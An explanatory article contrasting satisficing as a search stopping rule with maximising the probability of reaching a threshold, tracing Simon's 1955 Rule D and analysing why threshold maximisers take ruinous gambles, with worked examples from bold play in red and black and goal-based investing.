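# Satisficing as a rule for stopping a search and as a threshold on outcomes

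## What are the two things called satisficing?

Satisficing is choosing by a standard of "good enough" instead of looking for the best. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, described the idea in 1955 and named it a year later, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". Economists, psychologists, operations researchers and designers of learning algorithms now use the word for two different things. Some use it for a way of searching, in which you look at the options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. Others use it for the goal of reaching a fixed level of success, which means comparing every option and picking the one most likely to reach that level.

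The stopping rule and the outcome threshold both use a level that counts as good enough, which is presumably why they share a name, but they can lead to opposite choices. An agent that aims to reach the threshold will sometimes give up a safe result just below it for a poor bet on reaching it. It is much less obvious whether an agent that only uses the level to decide when to stop searching has the same weakness.

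*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of research and distinguishes models that include search from models that have a threshold but no search. It also records a looser use, in which any decision method that doesn't optimise counts as satisficing. That use is too broad to help here because it doesn't specify what the decision-maker does.

### Options, payoffs and the aspiration level

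An option is anything the decision-maker could choose. An outcome is one way things may turn out after the choice, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is. Most options could turn out in more than one way. A lottery is an option written as a list of possible payoffs, each with its probability, so a sure thing is a lottery with one entry.

The expected payoff of a lottery, or its mean, is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry, which has probability 0.4, and 0 if it rains. The expected payoff of leaving it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected payoff takes the umbrella.

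The aspiration level is the payoff that counts as good enough. Suppose it is 100, and that a decision-maker has three options:

- KEEP pays 95 for certain.
- GAMBLE pays 100 with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.
- LONG SHOT pays 1,000 with probability 0.2, and otherwise 0.

The expected payoffs are 95, 30 and 200. An expected-payoff maximiser ignores the aspiration level and takes LONG SHOT, even though it will end up with nothing four times in five.

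### The search satisficer

A search satisficer is a decision-maker that examines options one at a time and stops at the first that passes its acceptability test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing this way, and Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) breaks the procedure into two parts, neither of which refers to the best option: an aspiration level and a stopping rule that ends the search at the first satisfactory option.

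To decide whether to stop, a search satisficer needs only its aspiration level and enough information about the current option to test it against that level. It need not know how many options remain or what they are like, and it never ranks one option against another. The order of the options therefore matters. If two apartments would both pass, the apartment-hunter takes whichever comes up first, even if the other is much nicer. The choice thus depends partly on the candidate generator, the process that supplies the options and determines their order, which the rule does not specify.

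Setting the aspiration level well can take far more knowledge than using it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that a house seller needs nearly complete information about future offers to set the best possible acceptance price.

### The threshold maximiser

A threshold maximiser is an agent that compares all its options and picks the one most likely to yield at least the aspiration level. It is an ordinary expected-utility agent, one that gives every outcome a score and maximises the expected score. What is unusual is the scoring. The agent has a step payoff: 1 for any outcome at or above the aspiration level and 0 for any outcome below it. If X is the uncertain payoff of an option, its expected step payoff is

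1 × P(X ≥ 100) + 0 × P(X < 100) = P(X ≥ 100).

Maximising the expected step payoff is therefore the same as maximising the chance of reaching 100. Artinger and colleagues point out this equivalence when they discuss Borch's 1968 model, in which the decision-maker wants above all to avoid bankruptcy.

Researchers have connected this goal with satisficing since at least 1963, when Charnes and Cooper published *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*. They presented a "maximum probability" model, the P-model, alongside one that maximises an expected value and another that minimises variance. They offered the P-model as a way to study Simon's suggestions. Jaillet, Jena and colleagues (2016) still build on it in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*.

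Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) use the word more carefully in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. They keep "satisficing" for picking the first action that meets a target, and treat maximising the probability of meeting it as a form of optimising. Their opening pages also suggest how the two ideas came to be confused. When every action has one known result, each action either meets the target or doesn't. Under uncertainty, each action has only a probability of meeting it, and a natural next step is to look for the action with the highest probability. But that means comparing all the options, which the search procedure does not require.

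A threshold maximiser also needs information that the stopping rule does not require, namely the complete list of options and the probability that each will reach the aspiration level. Those probabilities are given in the example, but in practical planning problems they can be very hard to get. Jaillet and colleagues note that the calculation can be difficult even with a single constraint and independent, uniformly distributed random quantities, and that small problems with a simple structure can need hundreds of random samples for a decent approximation.

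### The gambling problem

KEEP cannot reach 100. GAMBLE reaches it with probability 0.3 and LONG SHOT with probability 0.2, so the threshold maximiser chooses GAMBLE.

Choosing GAMBLE is the hardest of the three choices to defend on ordinary grounds. Its expected payoff is less than a third of KEEP's, and at best it pays 5 more than KEEP. LONG SHOT is even more likely to pay nothing, but its prize is large enough to make up for the risk. Without LONG SHOT on the list, the expected-payoff maximiser would choose KEEP, while the threshold maximiser would still choose GAMBLE.

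The gambling problem is this tendency to reject a safe outcome just below the threshold and take a risky chance of reaching it, no matter how bad the losing outcome is. If GAMBLE's losing outcome were −1,000,000 instead of 0, its expected step payoff would still be 0.3.

The threshold maximiser gambles because its payoff jumps at 100, and merely capping the payoff would not have the same effect. A capped payoff rises with the outcome up to the aspiration level and is flat beyond it. The three options then score 95, 30 and 20, with LONG SHOT's prize of 1,000 counted as 100, so an agent that maximises the capped payoff takes KEEP. Payoffs that level off gradually also favour safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes AI systems that value each extra unit of resources less than the last and would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A threshold maximiser with an aspiration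 level of $100 would take the even chance.

An agent can also care about both the size of a payoff and whether it reaches the threshold. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to expected utility, and show that this is equivalent to using a utility function with a jump in it. Suppose an agent values payoffs one for one and gets a bonus of J for reaching 100. KEEP then scores 95, GAMBLE 30 + 0.3J, and LONG SHOT 200 + 0.2J. GAMBLE scores highest only when J is above 1,700, which is very large compared with the payoffs. The threshold maximiser is the extreme case, in which only the bonus counts.

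The level also has to be fairly definite for the gambling problem to arise. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that maximising the chance of meeting an uncertain target is formally the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the probability that it meets the target. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, the chances of meeting it are 0.095 for KEEP, 0.03 for GAMBLE and 0.2 for LONG SHOT. This is the same ranking as by expected payoff, with GAMBLE last. So knowing that an agent maximises the probability of success is not enough to show that it has the gambling problem, because that also depends on how sharply it defines success.

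### Three acceptability tests

If outcomes are certain, a search satisficer can easily test whether the payoff is at least 100. There are several reasonable tests for lotteries, and people who write about satisficing often leave it unclear which one they mean.

The **guarantee test** accepts an option only if every possible outcome reaches the aspiration level. It is based on Simon's requirement that all possible outcomes of the chosen option be satisfactory. The test requires a list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities.

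The **mean test** accepts an option if its expected payoff reaches the aspiration level. Stuart Armstrong uses this test in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a much-cited forum post on AI safety. His example is an agent that wants nine paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because the expected number is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another forum post, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, adds a search by having the agent take the first action it finds whose expected utility is above a threshold.

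The mean test is easy to confuse with a capped payoff. A reader of Armstrong's post illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble passes a mean test set at nine, but it is worth practically nothing if the payoff is capped at nine paperclips. Another reader objected that Armstrong's agent is not well defined, because nothing determines what it does when two options pass. A search satisficer avoids this problem because it takes the first passing option it finds.

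The **success-probability test** accepts an option if its chance of reaching the aspiration level is at least a stated figure. Shinriki and colleagues describe an example, a learning algorithm by Reverdy and co-workers that stops exploring once its chosen action meets the level with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is set in advance. If δ is 0.1, the required probability is 0.9. The test uses the same quantity as the threshold maximiser, the chance of reaching 100, but checks only whether that chance is high enough, one option at a time.

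With the aspiration level at 100 and the required probability at 0.9, the three options fare as follows.

| Option | Expected payoff | Chance of at least 100 | Guarantee test | Mean test | Success-probability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 95 | 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| GAMBLE | 30 | 0.3 | fails | fails | fails |
| LONG SHOT | 200 | 0.2 | fails | passes | fails |

GAMBLE, the threshold maximiser's choice, and KEEP both fail every test. LONG SHOT passes the mean test, which is the only pass in the table.

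### Who has the gambling problem?

These results can be read in at least three ways. One reading is that the gambling problem comes only from the threshold objective's step payoff. Changing the payoff would then fix the problem, whether the agent searches or compares every option. The capped payoff supports this reading, because it leads a full maximiser to KEEP.

The rule of stopping at the first option that passes doesn't settle what to do when no option passes. None of the three tests would let a search satisficer stop at either GAMBLE or KEEP, so after turning down a safe 95 it would still have to do something next. This is an objection to the view that a search satisficer escapes the problem because its procedure gives it no reason to hunt for the best odds of reaching 100.

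The more sceptical position is that the procedure only moves the optimisation elsewhere. The acceptability test could still favour risky options, as it seems to when LONG SHOT passes the mean test because of the size of its prize. An aspiration level set so high that only gambles can reach it could have the same effect, as could the relaxation rule, which determines what a search satisficer loosens when nothing passes. The candidate generator could also favour risky options before the search begins, by picking out those with the best chance of reaching 100.

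## What did Herbert Simon propose?

Both kinds of satisficing go back to Simon's 1955 paper, which describes a payoff that takes only the values 1 and 0, and a procedure for examining options in turn and taking the first satisfactory one. The paper does not describe an agent that maximises its chance of success. To get that agent, you have to combine the two-valued payoff with one of the standard decision rules that Simon was trying to replace.

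### Why he wanted a simpler rule

Simon's doubts about optimising began with a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–5, which he recalled in his 1978 Nobel lecture. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree about the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. Under the rule in Simon's economics textbooks, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each. They couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved in either use.

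The 1955 paper makes the complaint general. Simon sets out three standard rules of rational choice:

- Rule A assumes that the worst possible outcome of each option will happen, and picks the option whose worst outcome is best.
- Rule B picks the option with the highest expected payoff.
- Rule C applies when each option has one known outcome, and picks the option with the best one.

All of them need a payoff for every outcome and a complete ranking of those payoffs. Rule B also needs probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his evidence for the alternatives was also thin. He based them on "casual empiricism" and left it to others to find out how often people use them.

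### A payoff of 1 or 0

Simon's first simplification was a step payoff, which takes only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. (A version with three values covers winning, drawing and losing.) A house seller might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above that as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. Simon noted that the statistician Abraham Wald had used the same type of function to make problems in statistical decision theory computable.

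Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. He gave two answers. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before hearing of $25,000. Alternatively, if each extra dollar is worth much less to the seller than the last, a two-valued payoff may be a tolerable approximation to what the seller wants.

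The second answer, diminishing value, is a reason to treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike, but not to treat $14,900 as worthless. A capped payoff would avoid that sudden drop.

How much the drop matters depends on the decision rule. An agent that applied Rule B to the simplified payoff would be a threshold maximiser. Simon described Rule B and the simplified payoff within a page or two of each other, but he didn't combine them. He wrote a fourth rule for the simplified payoff instead.

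### Rule D

Under Rule D, the decision-maker first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, S′. The decision-maker then looks for an option a whose set of possible outcomes, S_a, lies entirely inside S′.

This is the guarantee test. Neither step uses probabilities, and a single unsatisfactory outcome rules out an option. Simon states that an option found this way assures a satisfactory outcome. When he later extends the rule to payoffs with several components, he treats an option's possible outcomes as components that must each reach a minimum, which he calls a guaranteed payoff.

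With the aspiration level still at 100, Rule D rejects an option that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. It also rejects GAMBLE, which reaches 100 with probability 0.3, and ranks neither above the other. A threshold maximiser would much prefer the first option to GAMBLE.

Rule D and the threshold maximiser agree if some option is certain to reach 100, because no other option can have a higher chance of success. If no option is certain to reach 100, the threshold maximiser still compares chances, but Rule D gives no answer. The gambling problem arises only in this second case, when the safe option falls short and every option that might reach 100 is risky.

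Rule D is more closely related to Rule A. If payoffs are 1 or 0, an option's worst outcome scores 1 only when all its outcomes are satisfactory. So if any options pass Rule D, Rule A picks from exactly those. If none pass, all options tie at 0 under Rule A.

Simon had considered tests that do use probabilities. In 1953, two years before the paper came out, he wrote a draft of it for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The draft follows Rule D with three variants for payoffs that can take any value. The first requires every possible outcome to have a payoff of at least some constant k. The second requires the expected payoff to be at least k. The third apparently limits the total probability of outcomes below k. These are, in order, the guarantee test, the mean test and the success-probability test.

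The published version leaves out the mean and probability variants without explanation. But even the probability variant only limits the chance of falling short rather than minimising it.

### Rule D at the chessboard

Simon thought chess players often choose moves in roughly this way in the middle game and endgame. Suppose White is choosing a 20th move and can recognise some positions, perhaps ten moves further on, as clearly won. White finds a move that would lead to one of them if Black made the reply White hopes for, and then checks Black's other replies. If they all lead to won positions too, White plays the move. If one of them does not, White can drop the move and try another.

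Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, looking ahead sixteen moves, eight by each player. He estimated that there were about 10^24 legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. The two- or three-valued payoff helps because White only has to notice when a won position has become a drawn or lost one, rather than score positions on a fine scale.

A threshold maximiser would instead estimate how likely Black was to make each reply and choose the move with the best overall chance of winning. That move could be a trap that wins against nine plausible replies and loses to the tenth. Under Rule D, White rejects the trap immediately on finding the tenth reply.

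White may never notice the tenth reply. The guarantee covers only the outcomes that the decision-maker has thought of and judged correctly. Simon makes this point about attacking play in his 1953 draft. An attacker's calculations are incomplete, some positions that look won may be defensible, and the defender's task is to find the lines that the attacker misjudged. So someone who follows Rule D can still take a bad risk by mistake, but they won't knowingly accept a risk just because its odds look better than those of the alternatives.

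Simon also compared his approach with linear programming, a method for planning under limits such as a fixed workforce or a fixed steel-making capacity. Planners distinguish between checking that a plan respects the limits and finding the best plan that does. They can add the requirement that the payoff exceed some amount as another limit. Once a plan meets all the limits, they don't have to ask whether a better one exists.

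### Taking the first satisfactory option

Rule D doesn't determine which option a person chooses when more than one passes. Simon addressed this by observing that people often examine options in sequence, and in those cases we can treat the first option they find satisfactory as their choice. A chess player who sees a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

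The sequence is therefore an addition to Rule D, which supplies only the acceptability test.

Simon acknowledged that satisficing predicts little in some cases. If two chess moves force mate, we can't say which the player will choose, because we have no theory of the order in which players look at moves. The house sale is easier to predict because buyers arrive in a definite order, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. When several offers arrive together, the seller still compares them and decides whether to accept the highest before the next batch comes in.

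The seller still needs an acceptance price. In an appendix to the paper, Simon works out the best one for a seller who knows enough about future offers, which is one reason people have been able to read the stopping rule as a form of optimisation.

### Available options and considered options

The other gap in Rule D is that all the options considered may be unsatisfactory. One remedy is for the aspiration level to fall after repeated failure. Another is for the decision-maker to look for more options, which is possible because Simon distinguishes at the start of the paper between all the options open to the decision-maker and the smaller set it actually considers. Simon called a decision-maker more persistent the more it relies on changing the set of options rather than the aspiration level.

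In a footnote to this passage, Simon describes giving "a number of students and friends" the economist Franco Modigliani's "hot-dog stand" problem, in which the payoff depends heavily on an uncertain event. They disliked an option that promised "very large profit or ruin" when they could not compute the probability. They were also very reluctant to keep to the options the problem allowed, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

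This anecdote is suggestive, but Simon gives no numbers, describes no procedure, and introduces it as "crude empiricism". It also doesn't test the gambling problem directly. The footnote doesn't mention a safe option just short of an aspiration level, and without a probability of ruin, nobody could have maximised their chance of success. It does show a response that a model with a fixed list of options can't represent, which is to reject the list and look for something safer.

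### The word "satisficing"

Simon did not name these ideas in the 1955 paper. He introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, in a companion article in *Psychological Review*, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. According to Artinger and colleagues, the article shows how an organism with very limited mental abilities can keep itself fed if its simple strategy suits its surroundings.

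In a passage from his autobiography that Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon connected satisficing with natural selection, which predicts only that survivors will be fitter than the competitors they beat. Simon's 1956 article describes an organism that has to find its way through a "life maze" and meet several needs that can't be measured on a common scale.

Such an organism follows a simple mechanism that happens to keep it alive. It never compares strategies by their chances of survival, so it is not a threshold maximiser. This holds even though survival is a threshold and an observer could reasonably score the organism by its chance of staying alive.

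Simon defined satisficing most clearly in his Nobel lecture, where he described ending a search at the first option that meets the aspiration level: "I called this mode of selection satisficing." On this evidence, the word referred to the stopping procedure from the start.

Simon did not always keep to this definition. Earlier in the same lecture, he discussed a method for planning factory production that assumes a mathematically convenient form for the costs and then computes the exact optimum. He described the answer as a satisfactory solution to the real problem because it is optimal only for the simplified one. He therefore counted a full optimisation as satisfactory, although it involved no aspiration level and no search through options. Later still, according to Artinger and colleagues, he thought "best so far" summed up satisficing better than "good enough". Both descriptions fit a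 seller with a fixed acceptance price, because every earlier offer was below the price and the accepted one is not.

### How the readings separated

The 1955 paper was slow to catch on, and Artinger and colleagues found only 35 citations of it up to 1969. They trace two research traditions back to it. The first deals with risk, where the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities. The second deals with problems in which nobody can list everything that might happen, or in which finding the best option would take too much computation. The two traditions are not separated by whether the decision-maker searches, since the first includes both models with search and models without it.

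The models without search start from the two-valued payoff. In an early example, the economist Karl Borch's 1968 model, the decision-maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy. A step payoff is easier to defend here than in the house sale, because a firm that can't pay its debts may fail even if the shortfall is small. The step function may be Simon's, as Artinger and colleagues say, but Borch added the maximising. In Simon's terms, he applied Rule B where Simon had applied Rule D.

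Later authors in this branch found the step too coarse because it makes every outcome above the level equally good. Some, such as Diecidue and Van De Ven, kept an ordinary utility function and added a bonus for reaching the level. Others took satisficing to mean that people can't tell acceptable options apart. Simon proposed satisficing as a kind of rationality, but Artinger and colleagues report that this literature often treats it as a departure from rational choice.

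In the models with search, options still come one after another. In most of these models, the decision-maker knows something about the options to come, such as the distribution of offers or the cost of another look, and the theorist calculates the best level at which to stop.

The second tradition stays closer to Simon's interest in what people actually do. In one of its examples, property developers go ahead with an office block or a shopping mall if they expect it to return at least a certain percentage within two or three years. But this tradition has stretched the word "satisficing" too, by including a decision tree developed for the Bank of England. The tree classifies a bank as vulnerable straight away if its leverage ratio is below 4.1 per cent, and otherwise moves on to the next indicator. The 4.1 per cent level is a cut-off for one piece of evidence, and the search runs through facts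 about a single bank rather than through several banks to find the first acceptable one.

### A recent formalisation

Some recent work still treats satisficing as a threshold on outcomes, without search. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) set out to give Simon's idea an exact mathematical form and checked their proofs in Lean 4, a program for verifying mathematics. They represent satisficing by an indicator function, in effect a step payoff with its threshold at x₀. If F(x₀) is the probability that an option pays x₀ or less, the expected value of the indicator is 1 − F(x₀), the probability that the option pays more than x₀.

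They also allow the payoff to be off by up to a tolerance ε, and prove that it still determines a single threshold as long as ε is below 1/2. If two thresholds both fit, the payoff between them would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible when ε is below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, a constant payoff of 0.5 would fit any threshold.

For these approximate payoffs, Li and colleagues define the value of an option as 1 − F(x₀) plus the tolerance ε times the length of the payoff range. In one of their examples, the payoff is never more than 0.8, but the range runs from 0 to 10 and ε is 0.2, so every option has a value of at least 2. The value therefore isn't an expected payoff in the usual sense. But options with the same tolerance and range get the same addition, so their ranking still depends only on the chance of beating the threshold.

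The model keeps Simon's aspiration level, his two-valued payoff, and his idea of setting separate levels for things that have no common measure. In one example, a firm wants a 15 per cent return on investment, 5 per cent growth in market share and a sustainability score of 70, and the model uses the probability of beating all three.

However, the model leaves out Simon's procedure. It has no sequence of options and no stopping rule, and it does not separate the options a decision-maker considers from those available. Li and colleagues say that their treatment of several attributes captures the habit of examining them one by one, but their formula is a joint probability, which is the same in any order. The model also drops the guarantee test, so an option with a 0.3 chance of success gets a score of 0.3, whereas Rule D would reject it. Li and colleagues conclude that people can make consistent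 choices with thresholds and without optimising. But anyone who used their score to choose among options would be looking for the highest score, and would need probabilities, which Rule D does not require.

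## Why does maximising the chance of reaching a threshold lead to gambling?

A threshold maximiser's payoff is 0 whether it falls short by 5 or by 95, so it will risk everything it has for a slightly better chance of reaching the threshold.

Scoring an option only by its chance of success is sometimes sensible. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) describes a man with $20,000 who owes a loan shark $100,000 and will die at dawn unless he repays all of it. A firm that faces bankruptcy, as in Borch's model, may be in a similar position. Most savers are not in that position, and *Hedging Goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2021) illustrates the problem by comparing a bank account that just misses the saver's goal with shares in a start-up.

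Suppose the goal is to end the year with at least the starting sum, and the bank account loses 1 per cent. The shares will either multiply in value by about 2.7 or lose about 63 per cent. Putting 0.6 per cent of the money into the shares is enough to reach the goal if the start-up succeeds, and leaves the saver with 98.6 per cent of the starting sum if it fails. Putting everything into the shares has the same chance of success but leaves only 37 per cent after a failure. A threshold maximiser has no preference between the two options. Krabichler and Wunsch point out that, in practice, buying any of the shares would be inadvisable.

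### The best chance that fair bets can give

In that example, the larger bet is no more likely to succeed. But an agent can often improve its chance of success by accepting a worse result if it fails.

Suppose the agent has wealth x, which is below its goal t, and can make any fair bet, meaning one that leaves its expected wealth unchanged. Take a bet that leaves it with t if it wins and L if it loses. If the chance of winning is p, fairness requires

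p × t + (1 − p) × L = x, so p = (x − L)/(t − L).

Suppose the agent has x = 95 and needs t = 100. A fair bet that would leave it with 90 after a loss succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability rises to 0.9 if a loss would leave 50, and to 0.95 if it would leave nothing. Money kept after a loss does nothing for the agent's goal, so it does better to stake that money too. If it could also go 1,000 into debt, its chance of success would rise above 0.995.

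For an agent that can't go into debt, no series of fair bets can do better than x/t. To see why, let W be its final wealth. Fair bets can't raise expected wealth, so the expected value of W is at most x. The outcomes in which W reaches t contribute at least t × P(W ≥ t) to that expected value, and the others contribute at least 0 because W is never negative. So

t × P(W ≥ t) ≤ x, which means P(W ≥ t) ≤ x/t.

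The agent can reach this limit with one bet, by staking all of x on a fair bet that pays t with probability x/t and otherwise nothing. The limit also holds for unfair bets, which lower expected wealth. Random's *Inequalities*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, proves the limit for every betting strategy that involves no debt and no knowledge of future results.

The same limit appears on a graph of the step payoff against wealth, where the payoff is 0 below t and 1 from t upward. A fair bet between two levels of wealth has an expected payoff on the straight line that joins their points on the graph. For an agent with wealth x between 0 and t, the highest such line runs from a payoff of 0 at zero wealth to a payoff of 1 at wealth t, so its height at x is x/t.

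This line and the flat stretch beyond t form the smallest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) above the step. The agent gains by betting wherever the curve is higher than the step, and the gap is widest just below t. *A Framework of State-dependent Utility Optimization with General Benchmarks* (2021) proves, for a broad class of payoffs, that the smallest concave curve is straight wherever it lies above the original payoff. The ends of the straight stretch are the two outcomes of the best bet, which here are success and ruin.

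### Betting against the house

Casinos offer worse than fair odds. In a game that mathematicians call red and black, a gambler makes a series of even-money bets, all with the same chance of winning, until she reaches her goal or has nothing left. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so a bet on red wins with probability about 0.474.

Suppose she has 20 units and needs 40. Her chance of success can't exceed 20/40, and how close she gets depends on her stakes. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, shows that if she stakes one unit at a time, her chance of success is

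((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^t − 1),

where p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p. For stakes of 5, the same formula applies with wealth counted in fives, so that x is 4 and t is 8. The table gives her chance of success at these odds and at the reverse odds, which favour her.

| Stake on each bet | Win probability 18/38 | Win probability 20/38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 5 | 0.396 | 0.604 |
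| 10 | 0.448 | 0.552 |
| 20 | 0.474 | 0.526 |

Small stakes do badly at the casino's odds because she loses, on average, 1/19 of the stake on every bet. If she stakes 20, she makes one bet and loses about 1.05 units on average. If she stakes 1, she makes about 298 bets on average and loses about 15.7 units. Her expected final wealth is therefore about 18.95 units in the first case and 4.34 in the second. Since she always finishes with 0 or 40, dividing these by 40 gives her chances of success, the 0.474 and 0.108 in the table.

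So a gambler may put everything on one spin to pay the casino as little as possible for her chance at 40, even if she doesn't enjoy risk. If she cared about expected wealth, she would do better not to play, because keeping the 20 units beats every strategy in the middle column.

### Dubins and Savage's result

Staking 20 from a fortune of 20 is bold play, in which the gambler stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal in one win if that is less. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that when the odds in red and black are unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the goal than bold play.

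In his version of the proof, Siegrist compares bold play with a strategy that changes the first bet and plays boldly afterwards. For example, if the gambler with 20 units first stakes 10 and then plays boldly, her chance falls from 0.474 to 0.461. If no such change helps from any starting fortune, no other strategy can do better than bold play.

*How to Gamble If You Must* (Dubins, Savage and Sudderth, a revised edition of the 1965 book) begins with someone who has $1,000 at a casino and needs $10,000 by morning, when any smaller sum will be worthless. A gambler who plays boldly stakes $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000 if the wins continue, and at $8,000 stakes only the $2,000 still needed. At roulette's odds on red, this succeeds with probability 0.082, and the upper limit is 0.1. With $1 bets, the chance is less than 1 in 10^400.

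Bold play is the best strategy for even-money bets, but bets at longer odds can be better still. If the casino keeps the same share of each stake but offers bets at any odds, the gambler can raise the chance of reaching the goal to almost 0.095. In the strategy Dubins and colleagues describe, the gambler repeatedly places very small stakes on very unlikely events, any one of which would pay enough to reach the goal at once. A threshold maximiser may therefore place many tiny bets on long shots instead of one large bet.

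Even in red and black, bold play is not the only optimal strategy. With 15 units and a goal of 40, bold play stakes all 15. Siegrist shows that the gambler does equally well by first playing boldly for 20 units, starting with a stake of only 5, and then staking all 20 on reaching that total.

The theorem also depends on the rules of the game. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proves that it can fail when the casino limits each stake, because a slightly smaller bet can leave the gambler better placed after a loss. Chen and colleagues report that it can also fail if the debt grows with every bet. These rules change the best way to gamble, but the threshold maximiser still has to gamble to have any chance of reaching the threshold.

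### When the odds are favourable

The ranking of the stakes reverses in the right-hand column of the table, where the win probability is 20/38. Each bet now raises the gambler's expected wealth, so x/t is no longer an upper limit. She does best to make many small bets and let her advantage build up. She succeeds with probability 0.526 under bold play, 0.892 with one-unit stakes and 0.985 with half-unit stakes. Siegrist proves that she can get as close to certainty as she likes by making the stakes small enough.

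*Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives a single rule for both cases in a version of the game where wealth changes continuously. The player maximises the chance of success by making μ/σ² as large as possible, where μ is the average rate of gain and σ² measures how much wealth fluctuates. Larger fluctuations bring this ratio closer to zero, which raises it when μ is negative and lowers it when μ is positive, so the rule favours bold play in the first case and small stakes in the second.

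Small stakes take time, however. The gambler who stakes one unit at the favourable odds needs about 298 bets on average. If she had time for only one bet, she would have to stake all 20 units. Investors with a deadline face a similar problem. Browne's *Reaching goals by a deadline* connects their best policy with a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if an asset's price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise.

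Krabichler and Wunsch give the resulting chance of success for an investor who can trade continuously in one risky asset:

Φ(θ√T + Φ⁻¹(x/t)).

Here T is the time left, and θ is the asset's expected return minus the bank's interest rate, all divided by the asset's volatility. The goal t is discounted for interest, and Φ converts a value on the standard normal scale into a probability. If θ is 0, the formula reduces to x/t, the limit for fair bets. With θ at 0.4, one year left and x/t at 0.95, the chance of success rises to about 0.98, and in the other 2 per cent of cases the investor ends with nothing.

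*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) finds that the best policy for reaching a goal does not necessarily move all the money into the safe asset, even as the volatility of the other assets grows without limit.

### Which feature causes the gambling?

A threshold maximiser chooses GAMBLE because the step payoff jumps at the threshold. Moving from 95 to 100 raises the step payoff from 0 to 1, but adds only 5 to the capped payoff. The upper limit on the step payoff can't explain the choice, because the capped payoff also has an upper limit and an agent with that payoff takes KEEP.

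Capping the payoff also stops the agent from taking any gamble that is unfavourable on average. A cap can lower a payoff but never raise it, so an option's expected capped payoff can't be higher than its mean. An agent with a safe 95 will never swap it for an option with a mean below 95, such as GAMBLE.

But the agent may still take a favourable gamble that could ruin it. If an option pays 100 with probability 0.96 and otherwise 0, its expected capped payoff is 96, which beats KEEP. Krabichler and Wunsch prove a more general version of this for a market where risky assets have higher expected returns than the bank. In that market, an investor who minimises the expected shortfall follows the same all-or-nothing policy as one who maximises the chance of success. Minimising the expected shortfall also maximises the expected capped payoff, because the shortfall is the goal minus the capped payoff.

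The match arises partly because, if wealth can't fall below zero, the smallest concave curve above the step is the capped payoff divided by t. This curve is a straight line up to the goal, so an agent that maximises it values every unit below the goal equally and has no reason to avoid large favourable bets. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) suggests replacing a stepped payoff with its smallest concave curve because some of its results require a concave payoff. A threshold maximiser that made this replacement would stop taking unfavourable gambles but still take favourable ones.

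Krabichler and Wunsch make the investor risk-averse by having the penalty grow faster than the shortfall. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, KEEP's penalty is 5² = 25. The option with a 0.96 chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.04 × 100² = 400, so the investor takes KEEP.

Even the plain capped payoff depends on how bad the losing outcome is. If that option paid −1,000 instead of 0 when it failed, its expected capped payoff would fall from 96 to 56 and the agent would take KEEP, whereas a threshold maximiser would still gamble.

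An agent whose payoff jumps at a threshold can still care how bad the losing outcome is. Suppose it values payoffs one for one and gets a bonus of 2,000 for reaching 100, as in Diecidue and Van De Ven's model. If it can choose only between KEEP and GAMBLE, it takes GAMBLE, which scores 630, over KEEP, which scores 95. But if GAMBLE's losing outcome is −1,000, GAMBLE scores −70 and the agent takes KEEP. The jump makes gambling attractive when the safe option falls just short of the threshold. A threshold maximiser is also indifferent to the size of the shortfall, so it takes GAMBLE however bad the losing outcome is.

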